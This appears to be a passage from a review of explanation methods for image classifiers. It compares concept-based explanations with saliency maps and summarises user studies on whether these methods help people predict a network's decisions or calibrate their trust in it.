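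ConEx also led on completeness, which here means whether the map covers all the important parts (0.78 against 0.76), and on telling classes apart (0.92 against 0.88). Its concepts in this test were the same five parts that the benchmark removes, which probably helped.

ConEx produces maps only for convolutional networks. For vision transformers, it can rank concepts for a whole class but can't yet locate them in an image. It is slower than Grad-CAM and depends on the segmentation model to outline concepts correctly. Because it uses relevance propagation, its maps may also keep an object's outline when the network has random weights. Repeating the sanity checks on these maps would show whether they do.

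### What people prefer and what they can predict

People may prefer an explanation that doesn't help them understand the network. To evaluate IBD, Zhou and colleagues showed crowd workers two explanations of the same decision, labelled "Robot A" and "Robot B", and asked which robot was more reasonable. At least 40 workers made 200 comparisons for each network and pair of methods. On average, they found IBD more reasonable than CAM, Grad-CAM and NetDissect. But the workers couldn't check what the network had computed. They might have rated an invented list of sensible concepts even higher, and would probably have rated an accurate report that "airplane" contributed to "crosswalk" as less reasonable.

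In a second experiment, workers saw two networks that had made the same decision, both explained with the same method, and judged which was more trustworthy. One network was usually more accurate, so one answer was usually better. With IBD, workers tended to recognise that ResNet50 was more trustworthy than AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18. They did better with IBD than with CAM. Although workers preferred IBD to Grad-CAM, they judged the networks about equally well with both, or marginally better with IBD.

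The 58 participants in the ConEx study saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates for the same class. They were correct 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% for ACE, which clusters picture segments into concepts, and 34% for multi-dimensional concept discovery. This is good evidence that people can recognise ConEx's concepts, but it doesn't show that the concepts help people predict the network's decisions. The study also didn't compare ConEx with saliency maps.

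*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) compares concepts with saliency maps. Its method explains a predicted facial expression with a line drawing that emphasises features such as raised eyebrows. In one study, 176 participants saw explanations for a fraction of a second and then named the expression. At the shortest duration, a thirtieth of a second, they matched the network's label more often with the drawings than with the original photo. Longer viewing didn't help them match the label with saliency maps. In interviews, 19 other people generally found these maps unhelpful without the photo underneath.

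However, the researchers asked which expression the image conveyed, not what the network would predict. The method also uses CLIP to adjust each drawing to resemble the predicted label. A drawing could therefore look clearly surprised even if the network had relied on something else in the photo.

Schrouff and colleagues tested prediction directly. They showed 40 pictures to 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners, who had to say whether a network's top label for each picture would be "zebra". One group received no explanation, another received ICS scores for the class as a whole, and a third received both these and the scores for each picture:

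| Pictures | No explanation | Class scores only | Class and picture scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 69% | 65% | 82% |
| Network correct | 66% | 66% | 84% |
| People disagreed about the label | 65% | 58% | 72% |
| Network wrong | 68% | 68% | 74% |

The scores for individual pictures helped considerably overall, but the gain on pictures the network got wrong was small and not statistically significant. The study had only 11 of these pictures, so it can't rule out a useful effect.

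The overall gain may also exaggerate how well participants understood the network. ICS measures contributions to the class probability, so large scores suggest that the network predicted "zebra", and scores near zero suggest that it didn't. For a picture of a cross between a donkey and a zebra, all the concept scores were zero, so participants could have guessed, without considering any particular concept, that the network had not labelled it "zebra". Some wondered whether they could treat scores of zero as a sign of a negative prediction.

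An experiment by Colin and colleagues, described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), used a design that reduces this problem. Participants studied five pictures with the classifier's predictions and explanations, then predicted its output for seven new pictures. One version used pictures of huskies and wolves, chosen to bias the classifier. A control group given maps that marked eye-catching regions but had nothing to do with the classifier predicted its output less well than people given no explanation. A wrong map can therefore be worse than no map, which makes the sanity checks important in practice.

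The black-border study by Achtibat and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison on a factual question. Participants gave the best answers with the concept-based explanations, even though they had rated them the least clear, which suggests that preference is a poor guide to usefulness.

The hardest test is whether explanations help people make better decisions with a network that is sometimes wrong. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues studied this in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), using concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and then use them to predict the class. Twelve people with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin pictures with help from a model that diagnosed 70% of them correctly. They could use sliders to correct the model's concepts and see whether its diagnosis changed.

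When the experts didn't change any concepts, they agreed with the model 82% of the time, which was more often than was warranted. When they changed at least one, they agreed with its initial diagnosis 66% of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that using the sliders helped the experts calibrate their trust. But the experts may have used the sliders mainly when they already doubted the diagnosis, in which case the sliders didn't cause the difference.

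Experts who also saw saliency maps were 82% accurate, compared with 75% for those who saw only the concepts. With so few people, this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09), but the difference is still a reason to test the two kinds of explanation together, since most studies treat them as alternatives.

In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with a model's advice. Seeing the concepts behind the advice, such as the total value of the player's cards, raised the share of good moves from 85% to 91% with an accurate model and from 78% to 81% with a less accurate one. Letting players change the concepts brought no significant further gain and sometimes increased their trust in the model more than was justified.

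### Which method suits which question

Saliency maps for many pictures of the class are the best starting point for finding a spurious cue that nobody suspects. They don't require a list of candidate cues, and repeated bright regions outside the object are easy to notice. If the cue lies on the object, as a watermark on a carton does, unsupervised directions such as those from DRSA are more useful. ConEx is a poor choice here because its concepts come from what a language model associates with the class and must overlap with the object, so its list would probably never include snow behind a husky. Any suspected cue should then be tested by adding it to some pictures and removing it from others, because complete and linear methods can fail to identify spurious features.

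Semantic vectors are best used to check a concept that someone already suspects of influencing a decision. If a hospital worries that a skin classifier relies on rulers in the photographs, it can collect pictures with and without rulers, make a vector from them, and estimate how much the ruler concept contributed to each doubtful decision. A saliency map can also help, because a ruler that stays dark in a reliable map is less likely to have affected the decision. But the final check should again be to run the classifier on an edited picture.

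Testing one concept at a time can miss combinations that matter. A network might keep the label "zebra" when either stripes or hooves are erased, but lose it when both are. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, 2026) uses concept erasure to list all the minimal sets of concepts that are causally relevant to an outcome. This method has the problems of erasure, including damage to overlapping concepts, so it works best with a short dictionary of clearly different concepts.

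An ordinary saliency map is usually enough to locate evidence, such as the part of a scan that led to a diagnosis. Grad-CAM is a sensible default for convolutional networks if its coarse grid is fine enough for the task, and guided backpropagation is best avoided. Separate concept maps are worth the extra work when several properties share the same region or when evidence for and against the class might cancel out. Covering the bright region and running the network again is a quick check on either kind of map.

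A person affected by a decision usually wants to know why the result wasn't different and what would change it. Heatmaps and lists of contributions to the winning class rarely answer these questions. A better explanation compares the actual outcome with the one the person expected, names the few concepts that account for the difference, and reports how much of it they leave unexplained. Any advice about what to change needs a separate test on a realistic altered input. For instance, reducing "low income" in a loan model's activations doesn't show what the model would do with a new application, in which a higher income might come with a different job and address.
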